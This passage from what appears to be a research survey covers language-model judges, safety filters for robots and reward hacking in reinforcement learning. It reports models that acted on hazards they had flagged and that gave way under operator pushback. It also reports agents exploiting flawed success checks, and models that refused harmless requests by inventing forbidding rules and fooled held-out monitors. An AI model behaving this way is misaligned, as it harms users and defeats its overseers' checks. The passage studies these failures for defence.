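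Over ten training runs of 100,000 steps, agents entered the water an average of 8,278 times without these rewards and 2,917 times with them. Both groups learned the best route. Some violations are typical when an agent learns a constraint through rewards, since it has to explore before it learns. The test needed only four judgements, which a programmer could have written in a minute, so GPT-3 would be more useful where nobody could list the hazards in advance.

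In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the rule change from one episode to the next. In one of their environments, an agent collects objects in a grid of lava, water and grass and must follow a written rule about which terrain to avoid. GPT-3.5 first condenses the rule, which may be long-winded or indirect. A smaller model then compares embeddings of the condensed rule and a caption of the agent's situation, much as ELLM did with goals. If they match closely enough, the predicted cost is 1. The agent trains on these predictions with an adjustable penalty weight and never receives the true cost.

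After the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model, the system caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of the steps it flagged were real violations. Agents trained with this system learned to avoid hazards about as well as agents trained on true costs, and in some tasks broke the rules less often. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made the agents more cautious. The figures fit this explanation, because the system would flag about 109 steps for every 100 real violations, which slightly tightens the budget for violations.

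On a map with one safe path through lava, condensing the rule cut violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule worked less well than comparing embeddings. Those models are old, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

### A conscience for text games

A penalty and a filter can have very different effects even when they use the same judgements. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) compared them in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling morally significant events with a severity from 1 to 3. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels.

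The researchers kept the labels for testing. During play, a language model called RoBERTa, fine-tuned on everyday moral judgements, read each possible action as a short sentence, such as "I take the wallet." If its immorality score exceeded a threshold, the system subtracted 10 from Q, the agent's estimate of how much reward the action would lead to:

Q′(a) = Q(a) − 10 if the action looks immoral, else Q(a)

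The subtraction is large enough to almost ban the action. In another version, the agent instead lost half a point of reward after each such action. The researchers also tested both methods with the true labels in place of RoBERTa's predictions. The immorality score in the table is the total severity of the harm an agent did to others in an episode.

| Method | Immorality | Share of game completed |
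|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, RoBERTa | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Near-ban, RoBERTa | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Near-ban, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The near-ban with RoBERTa reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its own results. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the reduction. With true labels, the near-ban prevented nearly all the harm, so most of the harm that remained with RoBERTa came from its mistakes. RoBERTa answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly.

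The gap between the two methods is less informative, because losing half a point deters much less than losing 10. These scores also don't show the advantage of applying a reward penalty after the action, when the consequences are known. The near-ban requires judging "I pull the lever." without knowing what the lever does.

The agents finished less than 4% of each game on average, so the experiment can't show whether the safeguard would still work when a puzzle seems to require theft. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, covers the same conflict between reward and harm in choose-your-own-adventure stories.

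### Written rules for robots

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, gave a model a written list of rules, called a constitution, and asked it whether an instruction to a robot would break any of them. Their benchmark, ASIMOV, draws on hospital injury reports and on photographs edited by an image generator to add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. People voted to determine the correct answers.

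Without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics raised this to 85.1%, and 128 rules that a language model had written and amended raised it to 87.7%. The rules made a much larger difference when the model was instructed to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. Agreement was 33.6% without rules and 80.9% with the 128 rules. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the 128 rules' results on the normal and reversed tests.

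The rules therefore helped a corrupted model much more than a sound one, which gained only a few points. The longest constitutions did best, but the 128 rules run to about 298,000 characters, which is too long for most people to review and slow for a robot to process. A list of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%.

The researchers also tried the model as a filter. They took seven dangerous driving commands from an earlier attack on robots, such as running into a pedestrian, and had a second model check each command against the camera images. It caught five of the seven with a plain question, and all seven when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned against claims that the scene was only a game. But all seven commands were dangerous, so a filter that blocked everything would also have scored 100%. In a live demonstration, the model did block a harmless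 action: it refused to let someone cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

### Missed hazards and needless refusals

Studies from 2026 measure both kinds of mistake. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) builds 500 safe and 500 unsafe household actions by changing details of the scene. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe when the burner is cold and unsafe when it is hot. The models received a complete written description, so they didn't have to interpret images. The last two columns of the table come from a second test, in which the same models wrote and then revised plans for whole tasks.

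| Model | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions allowed | Plans without hazards | Plans both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 84.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 50.8% | 30.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro missed fewer than 1% of unsafe actions but allowed only 77.3% of safe ones. These household tasks average about 22 steps. If the errors were independent, Gemini 3 Pro would let a safe 22-step plan run without interruption less than 1% of the time, and Qwen3-32B would do so about 22% of the time. A filter on a real robot would probably raise fewer false alarms, because the test used actions that are dangerous in another version of the scene, and most steps in a kitchen are more ordinary. Even so, a false alarm rate that seems tolerable for one decision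 can make a filter useless over a whole task.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether newer models act on the hazards they notice. Each of its 11 tasks pairs an ordinary instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as a request to put things in the fridge when one of them is a *Salmonella* culture. The models either answered questions about an imagined robot or controlled a simulated arm. In both cases, they had the same information about the hazard. If a model refused, a scripted operator objected up to three times.

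Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated robot arm. The whole increase came from three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10%, but they left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished when controlling the robot, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models. The simulator caused some of those failures. Claude Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in about a quarter of its hazardous robot-control episodes, nearly always after the operator had pushed back.

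In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. In one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its report, and then poured the bleach. These episodes support using a separate filter, because a model can identify an action as dangerous and still put the instruction first. A filter has no task to finish, and a designer can keep the operator's reassurances out of its prompt.

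Alt recommends such a monitor, which would check each pour or placement against the laboratory's records, but didn't test one. It might help less than the 73% suggests, because when the models were controlling a robot, they never mentioned the hazard in 32% of unsafe episodes. A direct question might have prompted some of them to notice it, though.

### Hazards the caption leaves out

A safety critic that reads captions will miss whatever they leave out, as other judges that read captions do. The caption "The gripper is holding the glass" fits both a gentle grip and one about to break the glass. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot asked to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. A rule about explosives will not help if the critic is told only that the object is a cake.

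Alt's results show how much wording can matter. In one task, the mug is only a picture on a monitor, so the robot should not try to grasp it. A text log described the mug as "on the screen", which most models took to mean a real mug standing on the monitor. The models acted unsafely in 50 of 60 episodes with this log and in 30 of 60 with camera images from the simulator.

The opposite happened when the robot had to light a candle under a curtain. With a text log that gave the curtain's height above the candle, models acted unsafely in 14 of 60 episodes. With camera images, they had to judge the distance themselves, and the number rose to 30. Text can therefore be better than an image if it contains the right measurement, but someone has to know beforehand to record it.

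One remedy is to state physical limits as rules. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the successor to the first ASIMOV benchmark, includes instructions such as a maximum load of 20 kg. A model still can't apply such a rule unless it can find out or estimate an object's weight. A fast controller that reads the robot's sensors directly is better suited to enforcing force and collision limits. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) argues for this kind of layering, with quick collision avoidance at the bottom and longer-term reasoning about physical consequences at the top. The language model would then handle hazards that depend on meaning, such as a clear liquid that could be water or bleach.

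### Safe steps in an unsafe plan

A robot can create a hazard without taking any step that a filter should have blocked. For example, it can safely turn on a burner and take a boiled potato out of the pot, but if it then leaves the kitchen with the burner on, it has created a fire risk. Farag and colleagues included such leftover hazards in their planning test, which had 243 tasks with an average of 12 possible hazards each. Leftover hazards alone accounted for 62% of the tasks that Gemini 3 Pro finished unsafely, but for the average model, most unsafe tasks involved hazards during the work itself.

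Qwen3-32B caught 91.8% of unsafe actions but wrote hazard-free plans for only 50.8% of tasks. Farag and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply safety constraints over long sequences. But part of the gap arises because a single mishandled hazard makes a whole plan unsafe. A model that handled each of 12 hazards correctly 91.8% of the time, independently, would get all 12 right only about 36% of the time. The test also asked models to write plans rather than check them, which may be harder. A more direct test of a critic would give it finished plans, some of them unsafe, and count how many unsafe plans it accepts and how many safe ones it rejects.

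An obvious fix is to have the model review the whole plan before the robot starts. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of hazard-free plans from 79.4% to 84.8%, but its success rate fell from 93.8% to 90.1%. GPT-5-mini's plans also became safer, but its success rate fell from 79.8% to 60.9%, and fewer of its plans were both safe and successful. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off in IS-Bench, another household test, where prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish their tasks.

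For leftover hazards, a rule translated into code may work better than another review. "All burners are off when the task ends" is easy to translate, and the check can run once at the end without interrupting the robot's work. Someone still has to think of the rule, but a language model can help by listing what people usually check before they leave a kitchen.

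## Agents that exploit the judge

As mentioned earlier, Motif's agents mostly earned the reward for finding NetHack's Oracle by making another monster look like it. They almost never left the first level of the dungeon. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues discovered the trick when they inspected the agents' play:

1. The agent stays alive, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
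2. It kills the mold, eats the corpse at once and starts to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like characters from other parts of the game.
3. It finds another monster and stays near it without attacking, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle. The environment's code detects an apparent Oracle next to the agent and marks the task as complete.

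### Misalignment by composition

The environment's success check was flawed because it tested what a nearby character looked like rather than what it was. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never found the trick. The language model's reward taught Motif's agents the fighting and survival skills they needed to find it. That reward may also have led them towards the crucial step of eating a corpse, because two offers to eat one were among the messages that the reward model scored highest.

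Once an agent had found the trick by chance, the task's reward would have reinforced it strongly. That reward was 50 with a weight of 10, so one success was worth 500. The judge's normalised reward had a weight of 0.1, so a message with a score of 2 was worth only 0.2.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition* because two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone produce unwanted behaviour when the agent trains on their sum. The term fits the results, but it makes the task's reward sound more harmless than it was. Agents trained on that reward alone did nothing objectionable because they never earned it. A stronger agent might have found the trick without a judge. On this simpler account, the success check was always faulty, and the fault began to matter when the agents became capable enough to exploit it. A designer who adds a judge's reward to help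 an agent explore should therefore re-examine the task's own reward.

The researchers also tested a corrected task, which counts a success only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often than they had appeared to on the original task. Agents trained on the judge's reward alone did only slightly better than the comparison methods. The Oracle is in one of two branches of the dungeon, and the researchers expect a reward prompt favouring that branch to help.

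The correction works because somebody had already seen the trick. Recording the deepest level each agent reached would have exposed the problem immediately.

### When the reward model is wrong

The judge's reward can be flawed. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues stopped dividing the reward by repeats, as Motif does, and instead used preferences meant to encourage exploration. Performance collapsed if the judge labelled everything in advance, and agents did equally badly if the reward model scored only the current observation. The researchers think the advance labels failed because the policy changes so often during training.

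Their theoretical analysis shows why this matters. They split the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return into three terms. The one that measures the reward model's error is

c E_π[ h(s′) − V*(s′) ]

Here, h is the value that the reward model assigns to the next state s′, V* is the highest value the agent could achieve from there in the simplified problem, c is a constant, and E_π averages over the states that the current policy visits. Suppose h is 5 too high in one kind of state and correct everywhere else. If the policy spends 1% of its time in such states, the average error is 0.05. If the agent learns to spend 80% of its time there, the average error rises to 4, even though the reward model hasn't changed. The fake grasp in the earlier calculation becomes a problem in the same way.

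Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues don't describe what the failing agents did, so some may have failed because the reward was unhelpful rather than because they exploited it. The prompt's role is also unclear, because they report telling the judge to avoid repetitive sequences, but the prompt in their appendix for this experiment contains no such instruction. Motif's own labels came entirely from old recordings and still worked well with the division by repeats. This suggests that outdated labels do most harm when the agent can collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly.

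### Planting a known bias

With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe how much of a score reflects quality and how much reflects bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a bias of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One scores an answer against a rubric, and the other checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature. The reward is

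proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, explicit self-praise and a particular layout. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, either to follow instructions or to answer health questions. They planted one feature at a time, which made eight training runs.

The average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score is half the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.1 means 20% of answers contain it. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step when the gap had reached about 0.1 and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

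Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, where the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to use blessing phrases in the instruction task or the layout in health answers, perhaps because it rarely produced them at first.

The odds ratio in the table compares successful and unsuccessful answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The last column gives scores on separate tests, IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for health. After training without a planted bias, the model's score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench.

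| Task | Planted bias | Hacking starts | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

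Within each task, hacking started earlier when the feature had a higher odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on good answers makes such a feature more common, which gives the model more chances to discover the bonus. There were only six runs, and the ordering is less consistent when the two tasks are combined, but Egashira and colleagues' experiments with trigger words support the same pattern. Self-praise took longest to appear in both tasks, yet it led to the lowest test scores, well below those of the untrained model.

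Most features spread quickly after hacking began, but the layout spread slowly. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in 66% of trials and the others in at least 95%. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 barely changed how fast the layout spread. How hard the feature was to produce seems to have mattered more than how much reward it earned.

CHERRL's clean score also comes from a language model, so it can contain biases that nobody planted. A separate bonus for one feature is also much simpler than a real judge's preferences, which may be mixed together. The experiment clearly shows how a small model exploits one known flaw, but it can't show how many unknown flaws an ordinary judge has.

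### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score should be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by treating the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as correct. That model scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

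The researchers used the judges to train three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b then scored the models' answers to 1,000 new requests. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect) and what happened when it supplied the reward.

| Judge | Agreement | Trained models' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
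|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 4B, reasoning learned with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Nearly all the models ended up with almost the highest possible score from their own training judge. Every judge without reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. Larger judges only delayed it and allowed a higher peak first. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers was a poor predictor of these results. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14B judge without reasoning did, but gpt-oss-120b gave far higher scores to the models trained with the 4B judge.

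But the rising scores did not mean better answers. In all 100 answers the researchers checked from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, the model refused a harmless request, invented a rule that forbade it, and declared its refusal correct. For example, it refused to write an essay about personal habits, and gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a 9. Scores for models trained with reasoning judges had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the models had found such strategies.

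The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment, GPT-4.1, which compared answers with a baseline model's on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of o3, a much stronger model, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It had learned to invent requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's. Models trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with scoring judges did much worse on Arena-Hard.

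Liu and colleagues call the reasoning judges more effective, but this is true only as measured by gpt-oss-120b's scores. The result was useless to a user who wanted an essay. Reasoning may have ruled out the easy exploits and left those that also worked on gpt-oss-120b. The judges may even have learned that model's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, since judges that learned to reason without imitation did not produce this effect. Training the judges on a different model's reasoning would test this.

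### From written answers to agents that act

In both studies, a language model answers one request and a judge reads the answer. Some of the exploits could also work for an agent that takes many actions in an environment, but others work only if the agent can write text that the judge reads.

| Type of exploit | Where it appeared | Available to an agent that writes no text? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a faulty success check | Motif's Oracle task | Yes |
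| Repeating events that score well | Motif without the division by repeats | Yes |
| Adding a feature that the judge favours | CHERRL | Only if its actions affect the caption |
| Making false claims about the task or answer | Liu and colleagues | No |

A NetHack agent can't tell the judge that its task was forbidden, because the game generates the captions, but it can choose actions that produce favourable ones. A computer-use agent can influence the judge much more directly, because judges often read its own account of what it did and it can type text that appears in their screenshots. Some judges have already approved tasks that such agents only claimed to have finished, even though nobody had trained the agents to fool them.

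Exploits can also be harder for a game-playing agent to discover. A chat model can produce a flattering sentence on its first attempt, while the Oracle trick took thousands of turns and considerable skill. The step numbers from CHERRL are therefore a poor guide to how soon a game-playing agent would find an exploit. CHERRL's explanation is more likely to apply to such agents, because an agent that often does something on its way to real success has more chances to discover that the judge overrates it.

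### Checking with other judges

An obvious safeguard is a *held-out judge*, which scores the agent's behaviour but doesn't supply its reward. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b this way, and it detected the hacking of every judge that didn't use reasoning. It missed the hacking of the reasoning judges because the models had learned to fool it too. The researchers had already added instructions against manipulative answers to its prompt, based on early trials. They then changed the prompt several more times to target the invented rules, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect the strategy.

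A held-out judge can fail even when the bias is simple. In CHERRL's instruction task, the model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. On IFBench, whose instructions a program can check, it scored almost 10 points lower than that model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features learned through hacking also raise scores from Arena-Hard's judge. A different kind of check is therefore more useful than another language model reading the same text. Depending on the task, it could be a program, a person reading a sample, or a judge that looks for evidence in the environment.

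An *ensemble* uses several judges to supply the reward, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. The agent then has to fool most or all of them. Liu and colleagues recommend ensembles but don't test them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues whose title reports that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. One reason is that judges can share mistakes. The Llama model's refusals based on invented rules got high scores from the 4B judge and gpt-oss-120b, and often fooled GPT-4.1 in creative writing, so even requiring all three to agree would have let many of them through. To find out whether the judges in an ensemble share mistakes, the designer has to test them on manipulated examples as well as ordinary ones.

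### Limiting drift

Designers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting policy π₀. Training then maximises

E[r] − β KL(π, π₀)

where KL measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

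Suppose an exploit appears in one answer in a thousand before training and earns an extra 0.5, like CHERRL's bonus, while all other answers earn the same. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the best policy uses the exploit in about 0.3% of answers. With β = 0.1, the share is about 13%, and with β = 0.05, it is about 96%. A real improvement that started out equally rare and earned the same extra reward would spread by the same amount, so a β large enough to suppress the exploit also suppresses much of what the designer wants the model to learn.

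The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty when training with judges that did not reason, and the models still hacked the reward. Wang and colleagues describe their training objective as including such a penalty, and hacking occurred in six of their eight runs. A KL penalty is even less useful for an agent like Motif's, which starts with random actions and has no sensible policy to stay close to. It makes more sense for an agent first trained on human play.

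### Stopping in time

If the true reward rises and then falls during training, the designer can save copies of the agent along the way and keep the best one. Liu and colleagues found such a peak with judges that did not reason. But finding the peak requires a trustworthy measure. With the reasoning judges, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave kept rising, so a designer who chose the highest-scoring copy would have picked a model that refused harmless requests.

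A fixed limit on training steps doesn't solve reward hacking either. In CHERRL, hacking began anywhere between steps 68 and 478 in runs with the same starting model and algorithm. Stopping every run at step 60 would have prevented all of the hacking, but it would also have cut off most of the useful training.

Designers can instead look for signs that the proxy and true rewards are diverging. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026) describes a detector tested on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments and five algorithms. The detector caught 81.7% of the episodes with hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. On language models, the corresponding figures were 78.6% and 74.2%, and warning signs appeared before quality declined.

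Using the detector to correct training reduced hacking by 54.6% in the reinforcement learning environments. One of the detector's signals, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, worked for both games and language models without changes. But tracking that correlation requires a trustworthy measure of the true reward, at least for a sample of episodes.

Wang and colleagues tested detectors that had no such measure. Their own detector is a language-model agent that reads training logs containing requests, answers, rubrics and proxy scores. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, runs calculations to test it, and narrows down when the change began. Across the six runs with hacking, its better version placed the start of hacking an average of 20 steps from the reference step, compared with 33 to 70 for general coding agents given the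 same logs.

A simpler monitor examined three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 points in training. It found no hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the proxy scores didn't help. A single self-congratulatory sentence may look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that the model wrote none earlier in training.

These detectors worked on completed logs, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have detected the hacking in time. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison also can't show how often the detectors would raise false alarms during training without hacking. After a correct alarm, the designer can restore a copy of the agent saved before the hacking began. If training then resumes with the same judge, the agent will probably find the same exploit again.

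## Feedback loops between agent and judge

An obvious response to an exploit is to retrain the judge on examples of it. If the designer does this repeatedly, agent and judge form a loop. Write πₖ for the agent's policy in round k and Jₖ for the judge:

1. The agent πₖ produces a set of trajectories.
2. A person, a program or a model labels them, and the designer fits a new judge, Jₖ₊₁, to the labels.
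3. The agent trains on rewards from Jₖ₊₁ and becomes πₖ₊₁.

The agent's behaviour determines what the judge learns from, and the judge's answers determine how the agent behaves next. If the old judge supplies the labels in step 2, its mistakes can pass to the new judge.

Many systems contain only part of this loop. In ONI, a fixed language model labels NetHack messages during play, while the reward model trained on those labels changes. In other systems, the judge stays fixed and its verdicts help determine which tasks the agent practises next. The same language model can also be both the agent and the judge.

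### Rewards that drift

As described earlier, ONI-ranking rewards only scores above a running average, μ. Zheng and colleagues also divide by a running standard deviation, σ. Leaving out the division for repeats, the reward for a message m is

r_int(m) = (r(m) − μ) / σ if this is above 0, else 0

Suppose "The door opens." keeps a score of 1.0 throughout training, while the agent's other experience improves. With invented values for μ and σ, its reward changes as follows:

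| Stage of training | μ | σ | Reward for opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Late | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

This drift can be useful, since it moves the agent from easy events to better ones. But the agent may still need to open doors. It will keep opening them if it has learned that they lead to larger rewards; otherwise, it may lose the skill. Drift also makes the agent's average reward hard to interpret, because the average can stay flat while the agent improves.

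The reward model's score for a given message can also change as new labels arrive. A designer can measure this by rescoring the same few hundred old messages at regular intervals. ONI-retrieval mostly avoids the problem because its stored labels never change.

### New tasks from old failures

A judge's verdicts can shape the agent's future experience even if nobody retrains the judge. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained agents to use five kinds of website, including a map, a forum and an online shop. Only about a thousand training tasks were available, so the system generated more during training.

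Training ran in eight phases. In each, GPT-4o wrote new tasks modelled on ones the agent had failed. A *critic*, a network that predicts the agent's chance of success, removed any task that looked too hard (below 5%) or too easy (above 75%), and GPT-4o removed tasks that were impossible on the websites. The agent attempted 500 of the remaining tasks, and the judge decided which attempts had succeeded. The system stored the successes for reuse in later phases and used the failures as models for new tasks.

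An 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 4.8% of the test tasks at first, 20.6% after imitating human demonstrations, and 42.4% after the eight phases. These scores come from the benchmark's own checks, not from the judge. DigiRL, which trains on a fixed set of tasks, reached 30.3%.

When the researchers used only the first phase's tasks, the agent improved more slowly and levelled off sooner. When they removed the stored successes, it got worse over time because it forgot earlier skills. Its performance fell below the starting level when they also removed a penalty for moving too far from the previous phase's policy.

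The judge was a language model trained once, before the loop began, on 12,200 examples labelled by the benchmark's checks. It was about 80% accurate, compared with just over 70% for judges based on GPT-4. The paper's main text lists WebRL's own runs among the training examples, but its appendix lists only runs by other methods. This discrepancy matters because the agent's own runs are more likely to contain its particular mistakes.

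In this design, the judge's two kinds of error have different effects. If the judge wrongly rejects a run, the system uses the task as a template for new ones, and the agent gets extra practice at something it can already do. If the judge wrongly approves a run, the system stores it as a success and may train on it again in later phases. The failed task also produces no new tasks, so the agent gets less practice at something it can't do. Because the critic is trained on the judge's verdicts, it may also rate similar tasks as too easy and remove them. Qi, Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but it is a reason to prefer a strict judge in any system that builds its tasks from failures.

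### An agent and its task writer

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge even more influence. The system has an agent, a judge and a task writer, and it learns to use unfamiliar desktop software by trial and error. The judge marks which of the agent's steps were right and describes how the screen changed. The task writer adds these descriptions to a guidebook for the software, then uses the guidebook to write harder tasks.

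For example, the agent first learns to add a rectangle to a slide. The judge approves the run and reports that a panel has appeared with settings for colour and transparency. The task writer then asks for a green rectangle with 50% transparency. If the judge had approved the run by mistake and the agent hadn't added the rectangle, the next task would build on a skill the agent lacked.

The agent trains over three phases, and the task writer's guidebook grows, but the judge stays fixed. The researchers trained the judge beforehand on 860 trajectories from the Chrome browser. GPT-4o wrote the judgements used for this training, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with the benchmark's checks. Across five other programs, the agent's success rate rose from 11.3% to 34.5%.

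The table shows the results on one of these programs, the code editor VS Code, with different judges and training methods. The untrained judge was ten times the size of the trained one.

| Judge | How the agent learned | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | No further training | 13.0% |
| Untrained, 72B | Imitating approved steps | 10.1% |
| Untrained, 72B | GRPO | 11.6% |
| Trained, 7B | Imitating approved steps | 23.2% |
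| Trained, 7B | GRPO | 34.8% |
| Trained, 7B | GRPO, with a penalty for wrong steps | 37.7% |

The loop did not improve the agent when the judge was untrained. On professional and office software, only 26% to 32% of that judge's approvals were correct, depending on how many screenshots it received, compared with 69% for the trained judge. The small declines in the agent's success rate, to 10.1% and 11.6%, don't prove that the loop did harm. The percentages fit 23 tasks attempted three times each, so the declines amount to one or two fewer successes out of 69. The gap between the two judges is much too large to be explained by a difference of one or two successes.

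Penalizing the step that the judge identifies as the first error in a failed run helped only in moderation. The success rate peaked at a penalty weight of 0.2 and fell to 23.1% at 0.8. One possible reason is that the judge sometimes picks the wrong step.

Sun, Liu and colleagues stopped after three phases because the gains had levelled off. *WebEvolver* (2025) describes the same stagnation in web agents that learn from their own trajectories. It addresses this by training a world model alongside the agent to predict the next web page, which improved performance by about 10% over existing self-improving agents. The real website shows whether a prediction was right, so the world model can be corrected without a judge.

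### One model as agent and judge

A *self-rewarding* language model writes several answers, scores them itself and trains on the scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that go further and train the policy and the reward model in a single step. Training that improves the model may then improve its judgement too, which would keep the judge from falling behind the agent. But if the model has learned something false, it will include the false claim in its answers and also score those answers highly.

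Such a model may also show *self-preference*, rating its own text above equally good text from another source. This bias does less harm in training if it is uniform. For example, if the judge adds half a point to every attempt at a request, the bonus cancels under GRPO.

A model's bias toward its own writing matters if some attempts resemble its usual writing more than others. Suppose two attempts are equally good, but the more typical one earns an extra 0.2. Training makes typical attempts more common, and because the agent and judge are the same model, such attempts may be even more typical of the judge's next version. The model's attempts could then become less varied without getting better at the task.

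In their experiments with favourite animals, Kim and Choi detected no transfer between model families. This is some indirect evidence that a shared origin matters, but they measured a planted trait rather than self-preference. Self-preference isn't a concern for an agent that produces no text, like Motif's.

### Loops without training

A feedback loop can arise even when a model's parameters are fixed, because its outputs change the world and the changed world becomes part of its next input. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that posts on Twitter to increase engagement. The agent rereads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and harm.

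Pan and colleagues use the term *in-context reward hacking* for a model that pursues an objective through a feedback loop and causes harmful side effects. It can happen when the model repeatedly revises an output in response to feedback, or when it changes its overall approach to the task. They report that neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. A test that examines one response at a time can miss it, since the first response may be harmless.

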